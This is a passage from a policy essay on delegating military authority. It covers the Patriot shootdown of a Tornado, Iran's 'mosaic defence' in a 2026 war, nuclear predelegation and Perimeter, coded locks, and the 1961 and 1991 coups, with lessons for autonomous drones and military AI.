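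The Tornado met the system's overly broad criteria and did not answer the IFF challenge, which explains the misclassification without any communications failure. The crew's isolation deprived it of a good chance to notice the mistake. The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website, similarly argues that a better-informed crew would have been more likely to override the automatic classification. FlightGlobal reported that the isolation caused the misclassification, but the Ministry of Defence's account does not go that far.

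According to The Cove, the battery was under weapons tight, a seemingly cautious status for a crew with such a limited view. It did not protect the Tornado, because the computer had identified the aircraft as hostile and the crew believed they were defending themselves. Weapons hold, the strictest of the three statuses, might not have protected it either, since Thibeau's definition also permits self-defence. A military that applied the statuses to autonomous weapons would have to decide what self-defence means for a machine. It could drop the exception for a loitering munition, which has nobody aboard, if it accepted losing a few munitions. Dropping the exception would be much harder to accept for a system that protects a ship's crew.

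In this case the delegation was valid, and the crew understood it and stayed within it. But they kept the same freedom to fire when they had less information than usual. A better rule might have required an isolated crew to wait longer or find a second source before firing. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. If the track had been a real missile, the same delay could have killed the crew. A force can weigh that risk more calmly in advance than a crew can in one minute.

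This case is also the closest in this section to the problem of military AI, because the crew acted on a computer's classification that they had little way to check. Still, the Patriot's computer matched tracks against criteria that people had programmed, and the crew decided to launch.

### Iran's provincial commands

Iran delegated authority across a whole force. In 2005 the Revolutionary Guard announced its "mosaic defence" doctrine, under the supervision of General Mohammad Ali Jafari. According to The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026), this led to 31 separate commands, and each unit has its own intelligence, weapons stocks and command system. The units can also call on the Basij, a volunteer militia, in a crisis.

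In *Mosaic Defence* (2026), which draws on press reports and think-tank studies, retired Indian air vice marshal Prashant Mohan writes that Iran's provincial commanders may act on general instructions issued in advance, without orders from Tehran. Every senior post also has several named replacements, an arrangement known as the "Fourth Successor" model. Iran combined delegation with succession so that the provinces could keep fighting until the replacements took over.

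After watching Saddam Hussein's highly centralised army collapse within about 26 days in 2003, Iranian planners wanted a force that could survive the loss of the capital. Mohan finds no strong public evidence that Iran rehearsed the full structure before 2026. In Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026), Andre Carvalho and Joao Rego, two doctoral candidates at the Brazilian Army's staff college, note that the full doctrine was meant to defeat a land invasion. Troops defending their own province are naturally limited to it, but a commander with missiles and long-range drones can strike far outside it, so he needs much more precise instructions about what he may attack.

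Decentralisation did not work well for Iran at first. In June 2025, Israel set out to kill senior commanders in the first 48 hours of a 12-day war, and Iran's missile salvos became less coordinated as the war went on. Carvalho and Rego argue that surprise left posts empty, and that Iran put mosaic defence into effect only in 2026, when an American military build-up had given it time to prepare. They also acknowledge that Israel's destruction of launchers may have weakened the salvos in 2025. The doctrine is therefore only one possible reason why Iran did better in 2026.

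The second test began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, defence minister, armed forces' chief of staff and Revolutionary Guard commander, according to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*. Iran still attacked targets across the region with missiles and drones for days afterwards.

### The strikes on Oman

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman. The Jerusalem Post reported that one struck a building where foreign workers lived and injured one person, while debris from another fell near fuel tanks. Oman was an odd target because it had recently mediated Iran's nuclear talks with the United States.

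Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, gave his account of isolated units the same day, after an Al Jazeera interviewer pressed him about attacks on Gulf states. Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "what happened in Oman was not our choice". He added that Iran had already told its forces to be careful about the targets they chose.

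| Point | What supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The Revolutionary Guard has 31 largely self-sufficient commands | Analysts' accounts of a reform that began in 2005 | Well supported, though outsiders cannot see how much freedom each command has |
| Strikes killed several of Iran's top commanders on the first day | Consistent reports, and later appointments to their posts | Established |
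| Iranian drones hit Duqm on 1 March | Press reports, and condemnation from Oman and the Arab League | Established |
| Some units were isolated and acting on general instructions | Araghchi's statement, which fits the doctrine | Plausible, but his claim |
| Nobody in Tehran chose to attack Oman | Araghchi's statement | Unproven, and he had a strong motive to say it |

Alternatively, Araghchi may have been offering deniability, so that Iran could put pressure on its neighbours without admitting that it had chosen to. His own statements partly support this. On the same day, he wrote on X that decentralised defence "enables us to decide when—and how—war will end", which is hard to reconcile with units that Tehran could not direct. In another interview, covered by The Jerusalem Post, he suggested that civilian sites in the region might have suffered "collateral damages", as happens in every war.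 The New Arab's *Iran's Araghchi denies attacks on Gulf civilian sites, offers investigation* reports another position. These explanations may concern different strikes, but a government that was sure its units had acted alone would have had less need to keep changing them.

The claim that Iran had "already" told its forces to be careful also leaves the timing unclear. If the warning came before the war, it was part of the general instructions, and the units either ignored it or found it too vague to follow. If it came after the strike on Duqm, someone could still get a message to them. Araghchi later recalled being cut off for three days, although during that time he gave the interview and told Al Jazeera he had spoken to the Omani and Qatari foreign ministers. As foreign minister, he was also outside the launch crews' chain of command, so he was not in a good position to know what each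 crew had been told.

Later reports suggest that senior commanders made the decisions. In April, Iranian opposition media reported that President Masoud Pezeshkian had criticised two of them for "unilaterally" escalating strikes on Gulf states, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. They were Ahmad Vahidi, the new head of the Revolutionary Guard, and Ali Abdollahi Aliabadi, the armed forces' chief of staff. If the report is accurate, some of the escalation came from commanders at the centre who were ignoring the president, not from units cut off in the provinces. But the report comes from a source hostile to the government, and it does not establish who ordered the attack on Duqm.

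But the doctrine predates the excuse by 20 years. The institute judges that the killings probably reduced Iran's ability to coordinate, and cites a late-March New York Times report to the same effect. Some units probably did act with little direction in the first days, but it is much less certain that this explains what happened in Oman. Both readings could be true, because a government that really has delegated authority can more easily deny responsibility for what its units do.

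None of this would relieve Iran's leaders of responsibility. Even if Araghchi's account was entirely true, he was in effect admitting that they had given out missiles and drones with poor instructions.

### What the delegation preserved and what it failed to limit

The delegation served its purpose of keeping Iran able to fight, and Iran avoided the sort of collapse its planners had seen in Iraq. It is less clear how well the separate commands fought together. Carvalho and Rego credit Iran with coordinated fires on several fronts, while Mohan cites analysts who saw it move from coordinated salvos to sporadic launches. He also notes that the commands depended on finite stocks of missiles, so they could operate independently only while their supplies lasted.

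If Araghchi's account was right, the instructions did not limit targets firmly enough. A commander told "to be careful" must still work out whether a port in a mediating country is off limits. By comparison, the brigade commander in the hypothetical case limited her approval by target, area and time. The instructions could have included a short list of countries not to attack, which a cut-off unit could have followed without contacting anyone.

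A provincial commander could at least have heard on the radio that Oman was trying to end the war, and held his fire. The Iranian case therefore shows how loose instructions can go wrong even when people interpret them, but it does not show how often an AI system would make the same mistake.

It is also unclear whether the instructions included any way to make the units stop. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center, whom Mohan quotes, called the model a "double-edged sword" because a force that is hard for an enemy to destroy is also hard for its own government to coordinate or restrain. A ceasefire order has to reach every unit that has permission to keep firing, and each unit has to believe it is genuine.

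Iran filled its top posts before there was clear evidence that central control had returned. Vahidi ran the Revolutionary Guard from the first day of the war, although he was not formally appointed until 10 August. Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father as supreme leader on 8 March, eight days after the war began. Araghchi later told Al Jazeera, as reported by The Jerusalem Post, that the system had "immediately provided a replacement". "Immediately" overstates the speed of a succession that took eight days, during which provincial units were supposedly choosing their own targets.

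There is no comparable date for when the isolated units came back under central direction. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in about April, which suggests that by then someone in Tehran expected the units to obey an order to stop. On 10 August, with the war under way again, Mojtaba Khamenei told the chief of staff to finish merging the general staff with the wartime operational headquarters. His father had separated the two in 2016. The Institute for the Study of War believes the merger is meant to speed up wartime decisions and improve coordination. Iran was strengthening central command even though decentralisation had helped it survive, but it could do so without abolishing the provincial commands.

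The ceasefire is an imperfect test of control because attacks on Iran's neighbours apparently continued. The institute cites a Reuters report that the Revolutionary Guard formed cells of Iraqi fighters to attack Gulf countries between late April and mid-May, and that the cells reportedly answered directly to the Guard. If so, those attacks came from a chain of command that was working well, and the Guard was trying to hide its role. A Gulf state under fire would have found it very hard to tell them apart from attacks by a unit that was cut off from command and still following old instructions.

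## What do nuclear forces show about authority delegated in advance?

Nuclear-armed states face the same problem as Iran's provincial commands. If an enemy kills the leaders first, somebody further down must be able to respond, but a wrong response could start a nuclear war. One solution is predelegation, in which leaders authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain contingencies. The American version is unusually well documented because presidents put it in writing and much of the text is now public. But no commander has ever acted on a predelegation, so the record shows how governments designed them but not how well they would have worked.

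### Always and never

Political leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when someone properly orders their use, and never to work otherwise. War on the Rocks credits the American political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never dilemma.

Nuclear forces can fail by launching without authority or by being unable to launch when needed, and a safeguard against one failure can make the other more likely. Suppose a president keeps the only copy of a code that unlocks every missile. No rogue crew can fire, but an enemy who kills her leaves the country unable to launch any of them. If she gives copies to seven generals, the missiles can still be launched after her death, but seven more people can start a war. Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third demand in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. The copies weaken that too, because they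 let generals make a decision that belonged to an elected leader.

Feaver and Geers still think predelegation has advantages over the alternatives. Presidential succession could be too slow in a nuclear war, because an attack might kill or isolate most of the people on the list, and few of the survivors would understand the war plans. Passing the President's powers down through the military would be legally doubtful, and it could produce several "presidents" at once as communications failed and came back. Under predelegation, the elected leader keeps the legal authority, sets the conditions for its use, and can take back control when communications return.

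Instructions given in advance have to work when nobody can check them. A commander must therefore hold everything needed to give a valid launch order. He could then also give an invalid one, and the crews receiving it would see no difference.

### Who can fire, and from when

A distinction associated with Feaver divides control over nuclear weapons into assertive and delegative types. Under assertive control, the weapons stay unusable unless the centre acts, so a force that loses its leaders fails safe. Delegative control lets crews fire even if the centre has gone silent, so the force "fails deadly".

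Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* that analysts have used the distinction to put each country in a fixed category. In his view, every nuclear state eventually gives the people holding the weapons the ability to use them, but countries differ in when. Britain does so in peacetime, as the United States did in the Cold War. Pakistan and North Korea would probably do so early in a crisis. China seems to wait as long as possible, perhaps until a nuclear weapon has already hit it. Much of this is inference from each country's strategy, because governments keep these systems secret.

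Narang uses "delegate" to mean transferring technical control, the ability to fire, whether or not the authority goes with it. Pakistan's leaders might transfer this control in a crisis while keeping the authority to order a launch. In peacetime they control the weapons tightly and store the components separately. If the Indian army mobilised, Pakistan would probably assemble its short-range Nasr missiles and get them ready to move towards the front. The crews would still need an order from the national command, but there might be little on the missile to stop them firing without one. They might also have little experience of handling nuclear weapons, and India might be attacking their communications.

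### Four ways of preparing for the loss of the leaders

| | Eisenhower's instructions, 1957–59 | Britain's letters of last resort | The Soviet Perimeter system | North Korea's 2022 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A defined kind of attack, with no time or no means to get the President's decision | Destruction of the government; the exact test is secret | Signs of nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the General Staff, once the General Staff has switched the system on | An attack that puts command and control of the nuclear force in danger |
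| Recipient | Up to seven top commanders | A submarine's captain | Reportedly, the officers on duty in a bunker | Not stated in the clause |
| Permitted action | Nuclear defence or retaliation, depending on the attack | Secret | Launch of the land-based missile force | An "automatic" nuclear strike |
| Limits | Targets vary with the attack; no subdelegation without the President's approval | Secret | No limits on targets reported | An operation plan that is secret |
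| Recall | The authority lapses when the President or a successor is reachable | Secret | Reportedly shuts down if contact holds and no further attack follows | No provision reported |
| Evidence | Declassified documents, partly censored | Secret letters, and outside analysis of the submarines | Interviews and journalists' reconstructions | A published law |

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower began with air defence. In April 1956 he authorised the use of nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft over the United States and its coastal approaches, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 White House analysis. He approved a broader authorisation in May 1957, and officials spent the next two years turning it into instructions for individual commanders.

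The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* records the instructions to the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. He could use nuclear weapons only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the President or someone entitled to act for him. He had to make sure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation", and it lasted only until he could reach the President or someone entitled to act for him. If the United States had suffered a nuclear attack, the attack had to be authenticated through procedures approved by the President, and the commander could retaliate only against the enemy identified as responsible.

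Eisenhower was just as careful about who received the authority. In June 1958 he told officials that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", according to Burr (2001). He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. That December, according to meeting notes released to the National Security Archive, he worried about subdelegation to officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, and wanted none without specific presidential approval. He also had the deputy defence secretary, Thomas Gates, meet the commanders to make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

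By 1964 the instructions covered four emergencies. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, described them to President Lyndon Johnson in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the President first? | What he may attack |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack on the United States from air or space is under way | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
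| An enemy at sea is about to fire missiles at the United States | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| The United States has suffered a nuclear attack | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| An enemy has launched a major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

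Bundy attributed the greater freedom in the first two cases to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was much less serious if the weapons would hit only military forces. The limit in the last case was meant to stop a battle in Germany from automatically becoming a strike on Moscow. The rule was still very permissive by today's standards. As Burr points out, the commander in Europe could have answered a conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons if it was overwhelming his troops.

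Some of the papers also dealt with what should happen after an order. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* requires the commander to warn his manned retaliatory forces that he may recall them before they reach the target area. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* summarises a February 1957 draft that limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and required them to report any use to the President immediately. The final wording may differ.

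### Where the instructions were weakest

The people holding the weapons could read even these carefully written instructions differently than Eisenhower did. Feaver and Geers recount that General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. Nothing in the published text of the instructions gives him that right, although parts of it are still secret. Gates's meetings were presumably meant to prevent this sort of misunderstanding.

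A standing delegation can also become outdated without anyone violating it. By October 1968, a plan called Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China in some circumstances if the President was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that the response could target either country alone. They also wanted any response to a conventional attack to stay non-nuclear, which would have reversed part of what Eisenhower had allowed.

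Changes of president created a further problem. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes how Eisenhower's staff showed John F. Kennedy the advance authorisations on 19 January 1961, the day before his inauguration. The National Security Archive says Kennedy then reaffirmed them only tacitly. A delegation this important should probably have lapsed unless the new president signed it, since its recipients would be acting in his name. But a lapse would have left a gap during the handover, when an enemy might think the government was distracted.

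Secrecy made all of this harder to correct, because very few people knew enough to notice an error. In 1964 Johnson publicly denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. One reason for the secrecy was that Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would learn of the instructions and restrict American forces or try to expel them.

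Nobody outside the government knows whether any nuclear predelegation still applies. Feaver and Geers write that the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of it in 1976. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites unnamed sources who claimed in 1998 that parts of it still existed. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes 2026) describes a 2017 email in which the command bases the authority to release nuclear weapons on the laws of presidential succession. That would be consistent with having abandoned predelegation, but it does not rule out a separate secret instruction.

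### Britain's submarines

According to Narang, a British missile submarine carries everything its crew need to launch, even if they have lost contact with London. In a sealed "letter of last resort", the prime minister sets out what the captain should do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are secret, so outsiders cannot assess their limits or how a captain would establish that the government was gone.

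Eisenhower told his commanders when they could decide for themselves, whereas a British prime minister can make the decision beforehand, including by ordering a submarine captain not to fire. A contingency instruction therefore does not have to expand a subordinate's authority.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to retaliate if a nuclear attack killed the country's commanders. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details.

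1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, sends a message to a radio bunker near Moscow. The message includes part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors check whether the bunker has lost contact with the General Staff and whether there have been nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment puts together a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmits it to sites as far as 600 miles away.
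4. Rockets at those sites take off and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
5. The missiles below launch without any action by their own crews.

American intelligence had watched a test of this in November 1984. A communications rocket took off from one site, and about 40 minutes later a missile was launched from Kazakhstan towards the Kamchatka peninsula.

The role of the people in the bunker is less clear. Blair describes a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest was automatic. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which relays an account from Wired, describes launch authority passing to whoever was on duty there. A 2012 West Hawaii Today profile of Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, also describes duty officers who might have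 to decide whether to retaliate.

If the officers had a real choice, Perimeter was an extreme form of contingency delegation that skipped most of the chain of command and gave authority to whichever officers were on duty. If they only followed a procedure, the General Staff had in effect made the decision in advance, and the machine carried it out. The Wired version seems more plausible because it is consistent with the account of someone who was there. But all of this is testimony or reconstruction, and Blair also relied on insiders.

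Both versions require more than a loss of communication. In the Wired account, Perimeter also shut itself down if the link to the General Staff still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack. The main danger is that the sensors could be wrong. RAND, an American research organisation, treats Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war with Russia. The risk may be current, since the system has been upgraded, according to a Russian news headline translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*.

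Yarynich later called it "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret, because a retaliatory system won't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. Feaver and Geers agree that publicity can help deterrence, but warn that too much detail can help an enemy work out how to defeat the system.

### North Korea's law

North Korea published its threat in a law passed in 2022. Under that law, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers command and control of its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. A fuller translation on the website We Are The Mighty adds that the targets include the source of the attack and the enemy's command. The strike would follow a plan decided in advance.

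The law also gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons, which raises the question of who would act if he were dead. The law's word "automatically" could equally describe a machine or officers who must carry out the plan without using their own judgement. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, reads the law as a commitment to automate command and control "at lower levels of authority", and worries that this would make a crisis less stable. Analysts in *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* were concerned that Kim might delegate launch authority to lower commanders. The law creates an organisation to assist him with nuclear decisions, but *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, expects its role to be nominal.

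The trigger is also much looser than the others, because command and control need only be "in danger". The attack does not have to be nuclear, and Kim does not have to be dead or out of reach. A conventional missile landing near a command bunker might be enough.

This vagueness has a purpose if the clause is mainly a warning. South Korea and the United States have rehearsed strikes on the North's leadership, and they are more likely to be deterred if they can't tell what would set off a response. But a colonel at a missile base would find the same words very hard to act on. North Korea may well have a clearer secret plan for such officers, in which case the law reveals little about the actual delegation.

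### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon in the normal way without the right code, and modern versions allow only a limited number of attempts. Narang notes that the United States had few physical controls on its shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe until it installed these locks in the 1960s. The locks separate possession from use, so a crew can guard, move and load a warhead without being able to detonate it. Anyone who stole the warhead would also need the code to detonate it in the normal way.

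A lock of this kind only delays a thief. Narang describes modern versions as difficult but not impossible to bypass, so a thief with enough skill and time might still succeed. A force therefore also needs guards and a way to find out that a weapon is missing.

The lock cannot stop someone who has the code, even if that person has no right to use it or the conditions in a delegation have not been met. Blair claimed in 1993 that the American and Russian militaries held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack, despite a widespread belief that the presidents held the essential ones. If he was right, the locks protected against junior crews and outsiders much better than against the high command.

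Coded locks also conflict with predelegation. If the only codes are in the headquarters and a missile destroys the headquarters, a surviving commander may have the authority to fire but not the ability. Feaver and Geers conclude that predelegation can work only if a coded lock can't block it, so the commander must have the codes as well.

In Blair's account of Perimeter, the General Staff partly solved this problem by withholding part of the codes until a crisis began. This reduces the risk in peacetime, but it loosens control when leaders are frightened and false alarms are most dangerous. Pakistan's move from central storage to assembled missiles has the same drawback.

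### Which lessons apply to military AI

Governments have few nuclear weapons, hold them centrally, and have not used them in war since 1945. Armed forces use large numbers of drones every day, and much of the value of drones depends on local decisions. A general rule that only seven people may authorise an attack would make drones almost useless.

Feaver and Geers compared advance delegation of authority for nuclear weapons and for cyber operations. Both involve speed, surprise and specialised skills, which favour delegating in advance. But cyber attacks are usually less destructive, and it is harder to tell who is responsible for them. They concluded that authority over cyber operations would have to be delegated further down the chain of command than nuclear authority was, and would probably cover only defence.

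Drone operations also require commanders to delegate authority further down the chain of command, which is easier to justify because a mistaken drone strike does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear one. But some parts of the nuclear approach do not depend on how destructive the weapon is.

The rule against acting on silence alone matters even more for drones. If a nuclear commander loses all contact with his government, something extraordinary has probably happened, whereas a drone crew may lose contact because of routine jamming. Suppose the 20 munitions in the hypothetical case could attack more kinds of ship once their link had failed. An enemy could then give them that wider range of targets by jamming the link, and perhaps lure them towards a neutral ship. Eisenhower's instructions required a defined attack as well as a lack of time or contact, and Perimeter reportedly required signs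 of nuclear explosions. A drone force should likewise want independent evidence before a loss of contact gives anyone, or any weapon, more freedom to attack.

An autonomous weapon's freedom to act should depend more on who else might be in the area than on whether it is being used for defence or retaliation. Eisenhower was more relaxed about weapons that would hit only military forces, and the same reasoning supports giving a weapon more freedom to intercept missiles over an empty sea than on an airliner's route. Giving weapons more freedom simply because they are defending something is dangerous, as the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado shows.

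The ban on subdelegation is much harder to keep. Eisenhower could have each recipient briefed in person, but an army with thousands of drone operators cannot. It can still name the posts that receive the authority and state whether their holders may pass it on. Training would have to replace Gates's meetings, and software limits would have to guard against some of the misunderstandings that training failed to prevent.

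Coded locks might still be useful in a different form. Requiring a code from headquarters for every attack would defeat the purpose of local control, and would not work when the link was down. A force could instead require a code to change the permitted area or target list, but let the sergeant in the hypothetical case use the recall command without one. The lock would be less useful against the contractor with administrator access, who is in much the same position as a general with the launch codes.

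The nuclear rule for ending a delegation also needs adapting. The authority Eisenhower delegated lapsed when a commander could reach the President again, although Feaver and Geers expect handing control back to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. A munition with a broken link cannot receive word that its commanders are back in contact, so its permission needs to end at a set time.

Drone forces use their instructions often, so they can discover from real operations that one is ambiguous and rewrite it. Nuclear planners never had this advantage. No crisis ever put Eisenhower's wording into effect, so the lack of any unauthorised nuclear strike is only weak evidence that the wording was good. With frequent use, though, an army that doesn't look for errors in its drone instructions could repeat the same error hundreds of times.

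There is now some agreement that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan cites a non-binding agreement in November 2024 between President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. He wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its formal nuclear decision-making.

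That principle does not specify which human should decide. A duty officer in Perimeter's bunker could satisfy it if he had a real choice. Shanahan also thinks that AI will almost certainly enter the systems around nuclear command, such as those that process intelligence and sensor data, and that decision-makers may not know it is there. Predelegated authority takes effect only after a particular kind of attack, so software that wrongly reports one could lead an officer to use authority he does not yet have.

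## Why should the person who can operate the system not simply take charge?

Succession rules and advance delegations both designate someone before a crisis. If nobody they designate can be reached, letting the person at the console take over because he is there and can operate the weapons would be a default transfer. It would be safer to let him take protective actions, such as recalling a munition, and defend himself and the people around him, but not order any other attack merely because he can.

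### The argument against default transfer

The argument has four premises:

1. The right to order an attack comes from appointment or delegation, within a line of people who have to answer for what they do.
2. Armed forces and companies hand out technical access for other purposes, such as maintenance.
3. If access brought command with it, someone could gain command by causing the disruption.
4. Several people may have access at once and give conflicting orders.

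It follows that access alone should not give anyone the authority to attack.

Appointment matters because it lets other people judge beforehand whether someone is fit to decide what to attack. It also lets investigators establish who was supposed to be deciding, because a computer log can show who pressed the button but not whether that person had been given the authority to decide.

The contractor in the hypothetical case has an administrator password because his company needed someone to maintain the software. Nobody asked whether he could weigh the lives of a fishing crew against the value of sinking a warship. He might be good at it, but the army has no reason to think so. This objection is weaker for the sergeant, since the army put him at the console and presumably taught him when not to fire.

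The more serious risk is that someone will profit from the disruption. If command passes to whoever is at the console when the commander cannot be reached, anyone who can get access, even with a stolen password, has a reason to silence her. A deputy also gains from his commander's death, but only one deputy is next in line, and he was chosen for that position and is known to everyone.

Conflicting orders are a coordination problem, and any rule that picks one person would solve it. An army could decide that the senior soldier logged in takes command of the munitions, which might work well for a small unit. That soldier would have authority because the army gave it to him, along with whatever training and limits it thought necessary. Under this argument, operators may therefore take charge as long as someone entitled to approve this has done so in advance.

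Two attempted coups show that having a weapon may give a person little power. He also needs the codes or keys that make it work, and people who will obey him.

### The French nuclear test of April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. A team at Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara, was preparing France's fourth nuclear test. In *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), which he edited with Henry Sokolski, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais reconstructs what happened from memoirs, interviews and official papers.

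The government in Paris told General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test, to bring it forward from 1 May and detonate the device on or after 24 April. General Maurice Challe, the leader of the coup, telephoned and asked him not to. According to a physicist's memoir, Challe told him to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry gave a vague answer. According to some accounts, he sided with the rebels for a day, while others suggest that he was playing for time.

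The base also answered to two chains of command, Paris for the tests and the Sahara area command for local defence and order. On 23 April the base learned that the area commander, General Gustave Mentré, had joined the rebels, and his headquarters ordered every unit in the region to obey Challe. An officer at Reggan could therefore defy Paris and still claim to be following a superior's orders.

Some soldiers at the base more or less openly sympathised with the coup. The colonel in charge kept the armoured units out in the desert sun on the pretext of an exercise. To move the device to the test tower, a heavily guarded convoy set off empty while an engineer drove the nuclear part there in his Citroën 2CV. Thiry's team detonated the device at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April, unaware that the rebel generals had given up about four hours earlier.

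Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, concluded that, contrary to a popular story, France did not set off the device to keep it from the rebels. Tertrais finds both versions too simple. He thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge, since a president who feared the device's capture would have ordered an immediate detonation. But that fear probably did influence Thiry's choice of day.

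The rebels could hardly have used the device as a weapon even if they had captured it. An automatic mechanism inside the tower assembled it, and the military held the key that started the mechanism. Without the mechanism and the key, the rebels would have had to design a new way to assemble the device and set it off. They could still have used it for blackmail, which the technical director feared.

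Both sides had to persuade Thiry because he had the device, but possessing it did not give him the right to judge between them. He also had delegated authority to choose the exact day of the test, and the weather gave him a defensible reason to wait. That discretion let him stay out of part of the dispute without refusing anyone's order.

### The Soviet nuclear briefcases of August 1991

The Soviet leader's nuclear briefcase was a portable terminal for authorising a launch. On the afternoon of 18 August 1991, the officers guarding Mikhail Gorbachev's briefcase at his holiday home in Crimea lost contact with Moscow. Coup plotters had put Gorbachev under house arrest, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, had cut his communications. When the watch commander asked a KGB general what was happening, he replied that it was none of the commander's business. In Moscow, the colonel responsible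 for the system heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates this testimony from a book by the prosecutors who investigated the coup.

Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* reported soon after the August 1991 coup attempt that the plotters had held the Soviet Union's nuclear release codes for 76 hours. They did have physical control of Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase for a while, but on 19 August its crew flew it to Moscow with its memory erased and handed it to the General Staff. Two more briefcases belonged to the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who was one of the plotters, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. According to Tsypkin, operators in Moscow deactivated both.

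The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* reports that Moiseyev claimed credit, telling an Italian newspaper he had changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless. He had a motive to say so, because some people thought he had backed the coup. Tsypkin calls him a supporter, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction saying this had not been established, and Gorbachev denied it.

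The Moscow Times distinguishes "authorizing" controls, such as the briefcases, from "enabling" controls, the codes that let crews fire the missiles. It compares the two to owning something and possessing it. Witnesses disagreed about whether the military could launch without the president. The colonel in Moscow testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system, but the head of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission said the General Staff could retaliate without him. The colonel may have been describing the normal procedure and the commission head an emergency one, but neither account makes this clear.

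The plotters also had trouble getting people to obey them. Tsypkin cites well-informed sources who say that the heads of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed to keep the plotters from commanding the nuclear forces. An assault in Moscow stopped largely because too many commanders refused to carry out their orders, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

The General Staff was much more compliant and accepted the KGB's interference with the president's communications. Tsypkin attributes this compliance to decades of fear of the secret police. The US senator Sam Nunn discussed nuclear command with Gorbachev on 2 September and was "not reassured", according to the National Security Archive (2021).

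| | Algeria, 1961 | Soviet Union, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Thiry's team had the device, with troops of doubtful loyalty nearby | The plotters had physical control of at least one briefcase, but the armed forces had the missiles |
| Codes or keys | The military held the key to the assembly mechanism | Operators reportedly deactivated the briefcases; the military held the enabling codes |
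| Obedience | Thiry eventually followed Paris, but the area commander joined the rebels | The heads of the nuclear services reportedly blocked the plotters, but other officers gave in to the KGB |

The plotters also had a possible legal route to the weapons, through succession. If Gorbachev died or left office, Soviet rules called for activating a backup briefcase for his vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, who was the plotters' figurehead. Tsypkin finds no evidence that anyone gave Yanaev one. Because plotters can gain from a disruption in this way, a rule that names the next person in line is safe only if someone independent checks that the post is really vacant.

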